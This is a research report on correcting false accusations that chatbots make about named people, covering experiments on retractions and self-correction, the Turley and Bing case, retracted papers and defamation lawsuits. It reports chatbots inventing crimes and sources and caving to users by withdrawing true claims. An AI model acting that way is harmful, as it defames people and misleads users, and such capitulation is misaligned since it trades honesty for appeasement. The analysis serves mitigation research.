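| Untrusted non-expert | 5.04 | not tested |
| Untrusted expert | 5.19 | 5.88 |
| Trusted non-expert | 4.37 | not tested |
| Trusted expert | 4.33 | not tested |
| Most trusted and most expert source | 4.55 | 5.24 |

In the first experiment, retractions from trusted sources reduced reliance on the claim by almost a point, those from untrusted sources had no detectable effect, and expertise didn't matter. In the second experiment, neither retraction helped, and students relied on the claim slightly more after the untrusted expert's retraction than after no retraction, though the difference was borderline significant. These students had rated the credibility of every message as they read, which Ecker and Antonio suspect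 made them sceptical of retractions in general. *Vaccination against misinformation*, a later paper, also found that trustworthy sources did no better than expert ones.

The evidence that a source's trustworthiness helps is mixed, and there is little sign that expertise does. None of Ecker and Antonio's retractions gave reasons, which may explain why even the best sources had so little effect.

### What a system that has just been wrong can offer

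A false claim about Vell is a failure of expertise, not of honesty, so if readers care mostly about honesty, the chatbot could correct itself almost as effectively as another source could. But readers may distrust the correction because the company behind the chatbot wants to avoid a lawsuit. In an earlier study by Guillory and Geraci, most people thought a retraction corrected a mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up and relied more on the original claim.

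According to Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, it is rational to keep relying on a claim if the source that retracts it is less credible than the source that made it. When a chatbot corrects itself, both statements come from the same source, so the parent can't decide which to believe by comparing sources. She has to consider instead how often the chatbot would withdraw a true claim.

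A chatbot might quite often withdraw true claims when a user questions them. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, note that chatbots apologise a lot, including when a user tells them that an answer was wrong. Suppose the parent thinks the fraud claim is as likely to be true as false, and asks the chatbot whether it is sure. To use invented figures, if the chatbot withdraws 90% of false claims when a user questions them, but also 60% of true ones, its withdrawal should raise her confidence that the claim is false only from 50% to 60%. If it withdraws 5% of true claims, her confidence should rise to about 95%. The chatbot should therefore add something the parent can check for herself, such as how to search the court's records.

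### A chatbot that corrects itself about spinach

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) is the most direct test of self-correction. In the study, 120 people talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation. Drew began with small talk about food. The conversation then turned to health, and Drew made a false statement. The false statements, neither of which was about a person, were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed.

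Participants rated how much they believed the statement, chatted a little more, and then received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage. At the end, they rated Drew's trustworthiness and expertise from 1 to 7.

| Who corrected Drew | Fall in belief, on a 7-point scale | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
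| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections did not differ significantly in how much they reduced belief (p = .638), but people thought significantly better of Drew when Drew had made the correction. The published statistics imply that the main analyses included only about 102 people. With groups that small, self-correction could actually reduce belief by about a point more than the webpage or about a point less than Dr. Kerry.

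Everyone received a correction, so the experiment can't show how much belief would have fallen without one. People who give a high rating often give a lower one the next time, but this is unlikely to explain most of the nearly three-point fall.

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. But they measured credibility only at the end, and no group talked to a version of Drew whose error went uncorrected. The gap of about 0.8 points could therefore mean that outside corrections lowered credibility, that self-correction raised it, or both.

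Participants' comments suggest that they took self-correction as a sign of honesty. One wrote that people who correct their own mistakes always earn more respect. Someone in Dr. Kerry's group decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to hide an intention to lie. But Drew volunteered the self-correction, whereas the chatbot in Vell's case would correct itself because she complained. A parent who knows that may give Vell the credit.

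Among people whom Drew corrected, those who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of .38). The other two groups did not show this pattern. The correlation is based on about 33 people, and Sen and Lee didn't assign how much each person shared, so something else about the people who shared more may explain it. The finding is also less relevant to a parent who has only asked who her son's teacher is.

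These results give the company a stronger reason than they give Vell to prefer that the chatbot correct itself. Vell wants the parent to stop believing the accusation, and corrections from all three sources seemed about equally effective at that. The company also wants the parent to keep trusting the chatbot. If she does, she may be more inclined to believe its next false claim about someone.

### When one AI conversation has to undo another

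*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could undo false beliefs it had created. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for the theory to some of them and against it to the rest.

When the model argued for the theory, participants' belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and another instance of the model rebutted each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In a second experiment, with the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

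People whom the model first misled and then corrected ended about 6 points below their starting level of belief in the first experiment and about 3 points below it in the second. People who heard only the argument against the theory ended 12.1 and 12.9 points below theirs. Some of the false belief may therefore have survived the correction, even though belief ended lower than it began. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of conversation had different aims and content.

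The results may also be too optimistic for Vell. Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the correction, and much of the benefit could fade within weeks. A model also has plenty of material for rebutting a conspiracy theory. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the model argued for it, then fell to 10 after the correction, which explained, among other things, that the trails are ordinary contrails. A chatbot correcting the claim about Vell can say little more than that the court has no such case.

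Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. This supports the worry about self-correction, because the trust it preserves could make the chatbot's next false claim more persuasive as well as its next correction.

### AI corrections of other people's claims

Some AI systems correct claims that people post in public, where bystanders read both the claim and the correction. *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey experiment with 1,576 parents whose children were not fully vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Most of the parents saw an imitation Reddit thread in which someone claimed that the vaccine increases the risk of multiple sclerosis. Either an account labelled "AI_checker" or an ordinary user then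 posted the same correction.

Parents who read the bot's correction had more accurate beliefs than parents who saw no thread, while the user's correction produced no significant improvement. The two effects may have been almost the same size, so this doesn't establish that the bot's correction worked better than the user's.

Only 46 to 60% of parents correctly remembered whether a bot or a user had made the correction, so the label can't have mattered much to the rest. The bot's correction also lost its advantage over showing no thread once someone replied with another false claim, that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. It made no difference whether the bot repeated itself, the bot answered the new claim, or a user did. If the company corrects the claim about Vell in a public thread and somebody asks why she really left her last school, the correction may do less good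 than it would alone.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 as a fact-checker in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false. The model correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but its verdicts didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks improved this ability by 18 percentage points. The overall result is now mostly of historical interest because the model was unsure about 13 of the true headlines and wrongly called four of them false.

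When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 percentage points, which suggests people will accept a chatbot's denial even when it is wrong. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by about 9 points. A hedge such as "I can't confirm whether Nora Vell has a conviction" could have the same effect. The evidence for this is thin, since the model was unsure about only two false headlines and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

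### Apologies and disclaimers

Ashktorab and colleagues tested which apologies people prefer from a chatbot. Their 162 participants watched conversations in which a chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman named Alice, cited an article that didn't exist, or got a booking time wrong. The participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that explained the error, and one that acknowledged the harm to Alice.

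People generally preferred the explanatory apology. They favoured the empathic one for the biased careers advice, and had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented an article, the error most like inventing a criminal conviction. But the researchers did not ask what people believed after the apology. The chatbot also followed each apology with something better, such as a real article, and it would have nothing equivalent to offer after a false accusation.

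Alice was the person harmed and also received the apology, whereas in Vell's case the chatbot would apologise to the parent for something it had done to Vell. Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, for whom a full apology sets out the facts of the wrong and reaches the victim. By that standard, the company should write to Vell and describe the accusation in detail, but keep that apology out of the chatbot's answers to other parents.

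Many chatbots also display a general disclaimer that they can make mistakes. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* summarises an experiment on a misleading article written by AI. Warning readers that AI systems make errors didn't reduce the article's influence on their reasoning, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the influence. A disclaimer may therefore be useful to Vell mainly as preparation for a correction. Its effect could be weaker in ordinary use, because people who see the same disclaimer every day may stop reading it.

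### Warnings on fabricated confessions

In one experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky measured belief about a named person. People watched a deepfake of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a general warning that deepfake videos exist. Others read that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group instead watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

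On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.73 with the general warning and 0.62 with the specific one. The control group averaged −0.29. The specific warning removed about 63% of the video's effect and the general warning about 58%. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, too few to show which warning was better.

The specific warning also lowered ratings of Carter's guilt when it was false. Viewers of a genuine confession rated Carter's guilt at 2.18 without a warning and 1.29 when the researchers wrongly told them the confession was a deepfake. If a company labelled a claim as AI-generated fiction whenever someone complained, people who really had been convicted of crimes could benefit too.

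What people saw in the video may have made the warning more effective. In another of the experiments, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning thought the video was fake. When they explained why, 32 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 22 mentioned the warning. A written accusation has no visual defects, so a correction has to persuade people without that help. Warned viewers also rated Carter about 1.3 points less suitable for a public position than the control group did, which would probably matter more to Vell than the guilt rating.

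A correction may also reduce trust in other information about the person. In the experiments on fake witness videos in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, viewers who read that a video was probably fake put less trust in a voiceover about the witness. A parent who learns that the chatbot invented Vell's conviction may likewise start to doubt that Vell teaches maths.

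People may recover more fully from a false claim when whoever invented it explains everything. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports that fake videos planted false memories of political scandals, though not consistently better than plain text did. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable changes in their beliefs or memories after debriefing. Debriefing is a kind of self-correction, since the researchers admit that they made the story up and explain why. A company could rarely explain as much about a criminal conviction that its chatbot invented.

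### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have varied the wording of a chatbot's correction and measured what readers then believed about the person it named. Ashktorab and colleagues varied the wording but asked which wording people preferred. Sen and Lee measured belief in claims about spinach and sleep, and they left wording to future work. Clark and Lewandowsky measured belief about a person, but their warnings came before the claim and seemed to come from a social media platform.

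In the missing experiment, participants would imagine they were parents and ask a chatbot about a new teacher. The researchers would invent several teachers and accusations, so that the result didn't depend on one story, and would check that no real teacher shared any of the names. For half the participants, the chatbot would first state that a court had convicted the teacher of a crime such as fraud. Each participant would then see one of five messages, padded with neutral details to the same length.

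| Message about an invented teacher, Ms Hale | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "Ms Hale's school has about 900 pupils." | The control: what people think with no correction |
| "Ms Hale has no conviction for fraud." | A plain denial |
| "I can't find any record that Ms Hale was convicted of fraud." | Whether hedging weakens the denial |
| "I'm sorry. Ms Hale has no conviction for fraud." | Whether an apology adds anything |
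| "Some of my answers wrongly claimed that Ms Hale had a conviction for fraud. I had no source for that, and the court has no case against her." | Whether it helps to explain the error and report a check |

Five messages, each with and without the accusation, make ten groups, enough to measure continued influence, backfire and harm to new readers at once.

No question would mention fraud until near the end. Participants would first write a short message telling another parent about Ms Hale, and the researchers would count how many messages mentioned fraud. This would measure whether a correction makes people pass the accusation on. Next, participants would choose which of three teachers should look after the money for a school trip, and rate how much they liked and trusted Ms Hale. They would then say how likely it was that she had a conviction. Questions about the chatbot would come last.

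Everyone would attend two sessions two weeks apart. Half would read the chat in the first session and half in the second, and everyone would answer the questions at the end of the second session. Comparing the two groups would separate immediate effects from delayed ones, and both groups would consist of people who came back for the second session.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two groups, of 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need

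$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 392$$

people in each group. Ten groups at two delays make 20, or 7,840 people. If a fifth of participants failed to return, the researchers would have to recruit about 9,800. That is a large experiment, but Chae and colleagues followed nearly 7,000 people in their work on fact-checks.

A second experiment could keep the best wording and vary who delivers it: the chatbot unprompted, the chatbot after the participant objects, the company, or a court clerk. If the chatbot's correction worked well unprompted but poorly after an objection, participants probably took the withdrawal as politeness. In that case, the company should check and correct the claim before anyone has to argue with the chatbot.

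## Cases in which published denials fed later AI answers

AI systems can find a published retraction as easily as people can. In at least one documented case, a chatbot repeated an accusation and cited the article that denied it. In tests with retracted scientific papers, by contrast, models kept using the claims without mentioning the retractions.

### Jonathan Turley and Bing

In the spring of 2023, the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), three of the five examples it gave appeared to be false. One said that a former student had accused Jonathan Turley, another law professor, of harassing her on a class trip to Alaska, and quoted a Washington Post article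 from March 2018. Neither the article nor the trip existed, and Turley says that nobody has ever accused him of harassment.

Volokh told Turley about the accusation by email, when few other people can have known of it. *Defamed by ChatGPT* reprints the column Turley then wrote for USA Today. In it, he explains that he had long ago stopped responding to false claims about himself, because repeating an allegation is enough to taint an academic. He responded to this one anyway and reproduced ChatGPT's whole answer about him, including the invented quotation and the citation.

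In the two days after USA Today published Turley's column, Post reporters asked the free version of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot Volokh's exact question. ChatGPT declined to answer. Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web, repeated the false claim about Turley and listed his column among its sources.

The Washington Post concludes only that the coverage "appears to have led" Bing to repeat the error. This caution is justified because Bing's model came from the company that made ChatGPT, so it might have generated the same accusation without the column and cited the column only because a search had returned it. Nobody reported asking Bing the question before that Monday, which would have helped to settle whether the coverage caused the error.

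Turley's column is the more likely explanation for Bing's answer, since Bing cited it and the question didn't mention Turley. ChatGPT's invented accusations against two other law professors could have served as a comparison, because the column mentions them without naming the professors. If Bing had named Turley but not those two, the column would be the obvious reason, but the Post doesn't report whether Bing named them. The evidence also comes from one chatbot over two days, and the test can't simply be repeated in ChatGPT because OpenAI later blocked Turley's name there.

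### How a search can return the accusation without the denial

Suppose Nora Vell publishes a statement that a chatbot falsely accused her of fraud, and a parent asks another chatbot whether she has a fraud conviction. A system that uses retrieval searches for pages that match the question. The school newsletter matches her name, and thousands of court reports match "fraud conviction". Only Vell's statement matches both, because the original chatbot made the accusation up. Searching by meaning instead of exact words doesn't remove the problem, since a denial and an accusation are about the same subject.

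Volokh asked about harassment at law schools, without naming Turley, and requested examples and newspaper quotations. Turley's column had all of these. A denial can therefore spread an accusation to people who asked about a general topic and had never heard of the accused.

Many systems then split long pages into passages and give the model only the ones that match best. In Turley's column, the passage that reproduces ChatGPT's answer looks like a news item when read alone, with a name, a university, an accusation and a dated quotation. His reasons for calling it false come in the next paragraph. Bing may have passed on the first passage without the second, which would explain the error, but Microsoft hasn't published what Bing retrieved.

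In the last step, when the model writes a summary, it can drop the "not" even if it has the whole page. Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, found that LLaMA-2-chat, Vicuna and Orca-2 often made up false content on four kinds of task with negation. Those models date from 2023, so the result is better evidence about systems of Bing's generation than about current ones.

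Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested five newer models on a related problem. He gave each model two versions of 59 passages of EU law, the original containing an error and the EU's later correction, and asked it to choose the version that applied.

Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each passage carried a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four chose the corrected version 99–100% of the time, and the smallest model chose it 65% of the time.

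The labels made the task easy because the prompt also stated that one version came from a correction. A model that receives Vell's whole statement is in roughly the same position, since the statement says which claim is false. A large current model would probably report it correctly. The greater risk is that the model receives only a fragment, so Vell should put "falsely" in every sentence that contains "fraud" and should not reproduce the chatbot's answer as a separate block.

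### Retracted papers that models still treat as sound

Scientific journals correct errors more formally than newspapers do, and their retraction notices are usually public and easy to find. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested whether such notices affected what ChatGPT wrote about 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of the papers, and the rest had corrections or had drawn serious doubts.

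The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small version of ChatGPT's model, to assess the quality of each paper's research from its title and abstract, 30 times per paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received average scores between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

A model that has information about a retraction may still leave it out when asked about a paper's quality. So the researchers also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and 1% described the claim as false. One claim it endorsed was about the earliest known species of cheetah, which scientists had named from a single forged fossil in a paper that the journal retracted in 2012. The model's answers were more cautious on some medical topics, and every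 answer about three COVID-19 claims expressed doubt.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three newer models, which anyone can download and run offline, whether 161 well-known papers had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, but the models still labeled 82% to 88% of them "not retracted".

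The three models had learned something about the retractions, because all three correctly identified the same 14 retracted papers, whereas independent guessing would have produced an overlap of about 0.5 papers. When they correctly identified a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reasons for it. They claimed that a sound paper had been retracted in only about 0.1% of their usable answers, but some of those answers included a detailed, fictitious retraction notice.

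Training data may explain part of this. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that the collection has no mention of the retraction for 79% of them. He didn't show that any model's mistakes came from that collection. An AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying in his study, and he co-founded a company that develops tools for such measurements.

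Models do respond to a retraction notice when it is in the text they receive. Thelwall and his colleagues had accidentally submitted two papers with the retraction notice in place of the abstract, and those papers scored 1.01 and 1.13 on a scale that runs up to 4. In the 2026 study, three papers had "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised this in eight of nine answers. Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* quotes the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff, who blames journals and universities for marking retractions so poorly that people overlook them too.

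Searching the web should help, but older chatbots didn't always use the information available online. In a test reported on beSpacific, GPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Neither this test nor Thelwall's covers the leading chatbots of late 2026.

A retraction can go unnoticed when a widely copied claim circulates without it. Turley's denial, by contrast, became a source partly because there was almost nothing else to find, and Vell is in the same position.

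Even an accurate record of retractions can harm sound papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included retracted and sound papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking, and papers by other people named J. Boldt. The chatbots wrongly described almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's sound papers as retracted, and about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers.

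The chatbots may have been guessing from the name. That is reasonable for a list on which half of one man's papers are retracted, but it would be a bad way to answer a question about Vell.

### Whether anyone believed the claim

Lawsuits also provide evidence about these cases, because courts ask who read a false statement and how they understood it. In Walters v. OpenAI, the journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl was the only person who read the statement, and he didn't believe it.

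According to the law firm Haynes Boone, Riehl doubted the answer from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader who had seen the same warnings and contradictions as Riehl couldn't have taken the answer as fact. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters couldn't recover damages because he had admitted that the statement did him no harm.

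Only one person had read the false claim about Walters before the publicity, and that person didn't believe it. Under the break-even rule for corrections, publicity therefore couldn't reduce total belief in the claim, but it could increase it. News of the lawsuit told many people that a chatbot had linked his name with embezzlement. Correcting the claim's readers was not a good reason to sue, though Walters may have had others.

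The case is weak evidence of what ordinary users believe because, as the media law blog Inforrm points out, the court gave a lot of weight to Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT and its limits. Google has made a similar argument about all users of its search engine. In James Keene's lawsuit over false statements in AI Overviews, it told the court that disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, according to Mealey's' *Google* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, in which belief in true headlines fell after ChatGPT wrongly called them false.

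Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has more direct evidence that people believed a false claim. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes a New York Times report that customers cancelled after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. Google's search box also suggested a legal settlement to anyone who typed the company's name. The company has an interest in blaming Google for lost sales, but customers' stated reasons for leaving are better evidence of what people believed than a disclaimer is. A federal court sent the company's case against Google back to Minnesota's state courts, according to Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*.

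Before Wolf River sued, any page linking the company to a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices would have been wrong. Now the company's own lawsuit contains that phrase, and a careless AI summary of it could be very close to the original falsehood. Nobody has reported this happening.

People may also believe a search engine over the accused person's denial. In a suit against Google's parent company, a Utah man named Murray alleges that its AI invented sex crime allegations against him. According to an excerpt in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, many people wouldn't let him explain, and others listened but believed Google. No court has tested these allegations.

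### What happened after people complained

Walters lost partly because he couldn't show fault. Later plaintiffs argue that Google was at fault because the false statements continued after they had told it about the problem. The activist Robby Starbuck makes this argument in the most detail. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his case. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) sets out Starbuck's account, and Bot Mutiny gives the corresponding dates for Keene. Neither man has proved his allegations.

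| Plaintiff | When he says he told Google | False statements he says came later |
|---|---|---|
| Starbuck | Posts on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 | 22 between 14 August and 17 October 2025 |
| Keene | Complaints on 27 and 31 May 2025, and again after 27 June | At least four between June and September 2026 |

A Google employee contacted Starbuck on the day of his first post. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had resigned. Keene alleges that Google apologised to him privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

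Judge Adams let Starbuck's case continue because Delaware law requires only that his account be possible at this stage. For example, he says Google's own AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly making things up. The objection is a good one, and the figure is weak evidence of reach. Adams replied that the court couldn't assume the system's output was always false. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the Georgia ruling on Walters, doesn't require proof that any reader believed the statement. A win for Starbuck therefore wouldn't show that any reader did believe it.

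Most of the 22 statements are different accusations, so Google's systems seem to have kept generating new false ones. Blocking one false sentence wouldn't have stopped that. According to the complaint, Google's AI did repeat one claim, linking Starbuck to the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol on four occasions in August 2025.

Starbuck had sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had made the same false claim. Coverage of that suit put his name next to the attack on many web pages, and Google's systems could have picked up the claim there. This is the closest the lawsuits come to a second Turley case, but the evidence is weak. Meta's chatbot had made the claim before any lawsuit, so Google's AI could also have made it without the coverage. Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI made up its sources, which would make it less likely that it was misreading real news reports. The claim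 linking him to a white supremacist, which he had publicised on X in 2023, isn't among the 22 statements, though he chose which ones to sue over.

The lawsuit spread the accusations further. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) quoted the complaint's summary of them, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) repeated several when reporting the ruling. The ruling lists all 22 in numbered sentences. Nearly every sentence attributes the accusation to Google AI, which should protect Starbuck if a search system retrieves that sentence alone. One sentence omits the attribution and reads as if the court were reporting a fact.

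The law gives people a reason to complain to an AI company, but not to do so in public. Volokh argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that a company could be liable under US law if someone alerts it to specific false statements that its system regularly produces and it doesn't take prompt, reasonable steps to stop them. A private letter is enough to alert the company, so Vell could quote the claim about fraud exactly without anyone outside the company learning of it.

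Courts can also order a company to stop showing false claims. The two publishers in the Munich case obtained a temporary injunction against Google's false summaries, according to UTS (2026). Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported that Google would appeal. News reports can explain such a ruling by referring to "two Munich publishers" without naming them, so that search engines have no new text to match to their names.

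### How often denials feed AI answers

These cases can't show how often a published denial leads an AI system to repeat an accusation. The Turley case is on record because reporters happened to rerun the question within two days of his column. It would have been much less newsworthy if Bing had ignored the column or correctly reported that the accusation was false. On the other hand, most people who publish a denial never have a reporter check whether chatbots repeat the accusation, so other cases may have gone unnoticed.

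Lawsuits are an even narrower sample. Reason counted two new US suits over false AI statements as the eighth and ninth. The plaintiffs had discovered the statements and were willing to have them discussed in court. None of the suits shows what the same systems would have produced if the plaintiff had kept quiet.

A score that *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes for AI systems that do scientific research could help to measure this:

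$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{papers cited in support of a claim})}$$

The score is 1 if the system never relies on a retracted paper without saying it was retracted, and the "max" avoids dividing by zero when the system cites nothing. For accusations, the numerator would count answers that repeat the claim without calling it false, and the denominator would count all answers about the person. If 4 of 100 answers about Vell mentioned fraud without saying the claim was false, her score would be 0.96.

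Researchers could use such scores to compare public denials with private complaints. They would have to allow for fame, since famous people are more likely to publish denials and chatbots can give fuller answers about them. Outsiders would have trouble finding the people who complained in private, but Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could identify them from their complaint records.

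## Blocked names, refusals and removal notices

A company that blocks Nora Vell's name doesn't have to publish anything, so there is no denial for parents to misremember or for search systems to find. But a parent who encounters the block can see that something is missing and will probably wonder what it is.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't finish an answer about anyone called David Mayer. It would start to answer, then delete what it had written and show an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Users and reporters had soon identified six such names.

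Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* looked for the reasons ChatGPT blocks certain names. OpenAI has given a reason only for Mayer.

| Name | Possible reason for the block |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood, an Australian mayor | He threatened to sue over a false claim in 2023, and OpenAI agreed to filter it out |
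| Jonathan Turley | He wrote about ChatGPT's false claim in 2023, but says OpenAI never contacted him |
| Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert | He posted in 2023 about using European law to make OpenAI delete his data |
| Jonathan Zittrain | None known, and he says he didn't ask for it |
| David Faber, an American news anchor | None known |
| David Mayer | OpenAI says one of its tools flagged the name by mistake |

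Ars Technica attributes the errors to a hard-coded output filter. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which lets developers use the company's models directly, so OpenAI had apparently added a rule to the ChatGPT website rather than changing the models. The rule must have checked ChatGPT's answers as well as users' questions, because the error also appeared when someone asked the chatbot to read "reyam divad" from right to left.

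A filter doesn't stop the model from generating the accusation, so people who reach the model without going through the filter can still see it. Changing the model itself would prevent this, if the change worked. The filter also blocks any text containing the name, whoever it refers to. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't get help with a class list, and an engineer showed that hiding the name in faint type inside an image would stop a stranger's chat. Ars Technica expected ChatGPT to be unable to discuss the site's article about the filter. By the same logic, ChatGPT couldn't have told anyone that the accusation against Turley was false.

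Techdirt objected that Ars Technica was only speculating about the reasons. The evidence is good for Hood, whose name was already causing errors about a month after he threatened to sue, but it is mostly analogy for the others. The Ars Technica reporter replied that OpenAI had never disputed his account, but OpenAI told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual cases, so its silence doesn't confirm much. Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI, could still get ChatGPT to print his name.

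### What people made of the silence

404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Many posters there decided he was David Mayer de Rothschild, whose banking family is a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. Rothschild said he had made no request to OpenAI, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally.

Other people thought the name was blocked because of a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias, and the confusion had disrupted the historian's travel, banking and post for years. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) retold his story, but OpenAI wouldn't say whether the error was related to him.

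Blocking a name leaves readers to guess at an accusation that an unprompted denial would at least have stated. A parent who gets an error on Vell's name might imagine something worse than fraud. She might also be wrong to assume there was an accusation, since ChatGPT is known to have made one against only two of the six people on the list. Nobody seems to have surveyed users about what they believed, so we know from forum posts which theories people came up with, but not how common they were.

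When trying to explain the block, Ars Technica, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal all retold ChatGPT's false claims about Hood and Turley, some twenty months after the original publicity. The Wall Street Journal added the claim about Walters, whose name wasn't on the list. It put all three men and the accusations against them in one sentence and said in the next that no evidence supports any of the accusations. A search system that retrieved only the first sentence would miss the correction. The New York Times called the accusations that ChatGPT had cited against Turley "seemingly nonexistent", a weaker phrase than "false".

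The block on Hood's name had been in place since 2023, and hardly anyone outside technology sites had paid attention to it. The publicity came from the mistaken block on Mayer's name. So a person can request and get a quiet remedy, then return to the news because the company put a stranger's name on the same list. The coverage almost certainly spread the accusations further, but how much further is unknown.

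OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that the block on David Mayer's name was an error, and removed it by 3 December 2024. Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT now replied that the name was fairly common and asked which David Mayer the user meant. The other five names still caused errors that week. Turley complained to The New York Times that he had been "effectively erased" after pointing out a mistake.

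### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

Hiding a false claim may also fall short of what European law requires. The privacy group noyb is testing this in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025) on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he was serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons. According to the complaint, the answer also gave his real home town and the right number of sons.

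The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law. The article requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune (further train) the model until it produces accurate results about Holmen. noyb also suggests a fine.

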